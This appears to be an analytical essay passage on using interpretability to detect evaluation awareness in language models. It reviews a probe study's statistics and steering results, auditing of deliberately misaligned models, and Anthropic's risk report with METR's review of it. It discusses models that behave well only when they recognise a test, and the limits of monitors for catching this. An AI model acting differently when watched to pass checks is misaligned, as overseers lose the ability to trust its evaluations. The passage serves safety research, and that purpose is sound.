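The unit is v scaled to length 1. A low activation means the model represents the prompt as an evaluation, and a high one means it represents the prompt as real use. The pairs are a sensible choice because both halves have the same format, so the usual differences between benchmarks and chats can't have shaped the direction.

The test compared real users' requests with prompts from MASK, a dataset for measuring honesty, and these were less well matched than the training pairs. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 in every model (0.5 is chance). A random direction did not separate the two sets in the same way, so the result doesn't come from some general property of the activations. But this control can't rule out a response to format or subject matter, and neither can the matched training pairs, because a direction can respond to more than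 the difference used to produce it. Some layers did worse than chance, so reporting the best one also overstates the unit's performance.

Heidari and colleagues then compared the unit's activation with what the models wrote. The language model GPT-5.4 scored three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the evaluation). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The rank correlation between these scores and the unit's activation was at most 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models the unit's best correlation was lower than the best for random directions.

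They conclude that what models represent often differs from what they write. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because almost every score is the same. If 5% of answers score 1 and the rest score 0, even a unit that ranks them perfectly can reach a correlation of only about 0.38. For the model with the fewest nonzero scores, 0.17% of its answers, the maximum is about 0.07. The largest correlation, 0.188 in Qwen3-32B, is therefore roughly half of what was possible. However, random directions reached 0.134 in the same model, so there is still little evidence that the unit is special.

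Steering had a clearer effect, and pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average score in three of the four models steered. The largest rise was about 0.7 points in Olmo3-7B and about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Pushing the other way didn't reliably lower the score, because it was already very low. Very strong steering degraded the output, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing.

This shows that steering along the direction can make a model write about evaluation. But the direction came from prompts about an "AI evaluator", so steering may only have made evaluators a topic of conversation, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did with the bridge. Testing whether it changes the model's view of its own situation would require measuring something the prompts didn't mention, such as whether the model becomes more honest on the MASK questions.

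Heidari and colleagues also followed the two Olmo models through training. The direction already separated the two kinds of prompt to some extent before any assistant training. It changed during the first stage of that training, where the cosine similarity between the directions before and after was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. It then barely changed, with a similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages. For these models, a probe made after the first stage would probably still match the model's direction later on, but one made earlier would need new tests.

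### Why developers look inside at all

A model that behaves well only because someone is watching will pass behavioural tests, however many are run. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason to study the model's mechanisms as well. They compare the two kinds of evidence, discuss how to combine them, and treat interpretability as one method among many.

Anthropic's system cards present the analysis of a model's internals alongside behavioural audits, external testing and reports from staff who have used the model. With this other evidence available, a unit with an imperfect label can still be useful. If a "fake or suspicious content" feature is active during a test, that is a good reason to make the scenario more realistic and run it again, even though it doesn't prove that the model has recognised the test.

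The best evidence for this kind of use comes from models with known faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the written descriptions of activations did better than those using baseline methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. An investigator can reach the right answer even when some of the descriptions are wrong, because they can use the descriptions to decide where to look and then check the idea with other tests. But because the fault was planted, the result doesn't show how often the same agents would miss one that arose by accident.

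### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

A search for leads needs much less evidence than a claim that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes the larger claim. One step in its argument is that severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour broadly, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this step with four considerations:

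1. its experience with earlier models
2. its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment
3. the particular training that the current models received
4. its alignment assessment of those models

The alignment assessments in Anthropic's system cards include analyses of model internals, so evidence from units would enter mainly through the fourth, where it serves as assurance.

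An inactive deception feature may not add to the behavioural evidence that a model is honest. Suppose a model behaves honestly because it recognises a test. The behavioural test finds no deception, and the deception feature stays inactive because no deception is taking place. Both results are correct, but neither shows how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent reasons for confidence. An evaluation-awareness unit is more useful here because it could reveal that the test had failed. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

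METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Evidence from inside the models was therefore not the main basis for this conclusion. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

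Jurkovic and colleagues could not have tested that evidence either. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had only Anthropic's account of any evidence about features or probes. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

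The terms of future reviews are expected to change, since Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators. A reviewer could then choose the inputs. They might test a deception feature with honest discussions of fraud, lies about unrelated subjects, and a model with a hidden fault that Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't know about. This would let the reviewer count both misses and false alarms.
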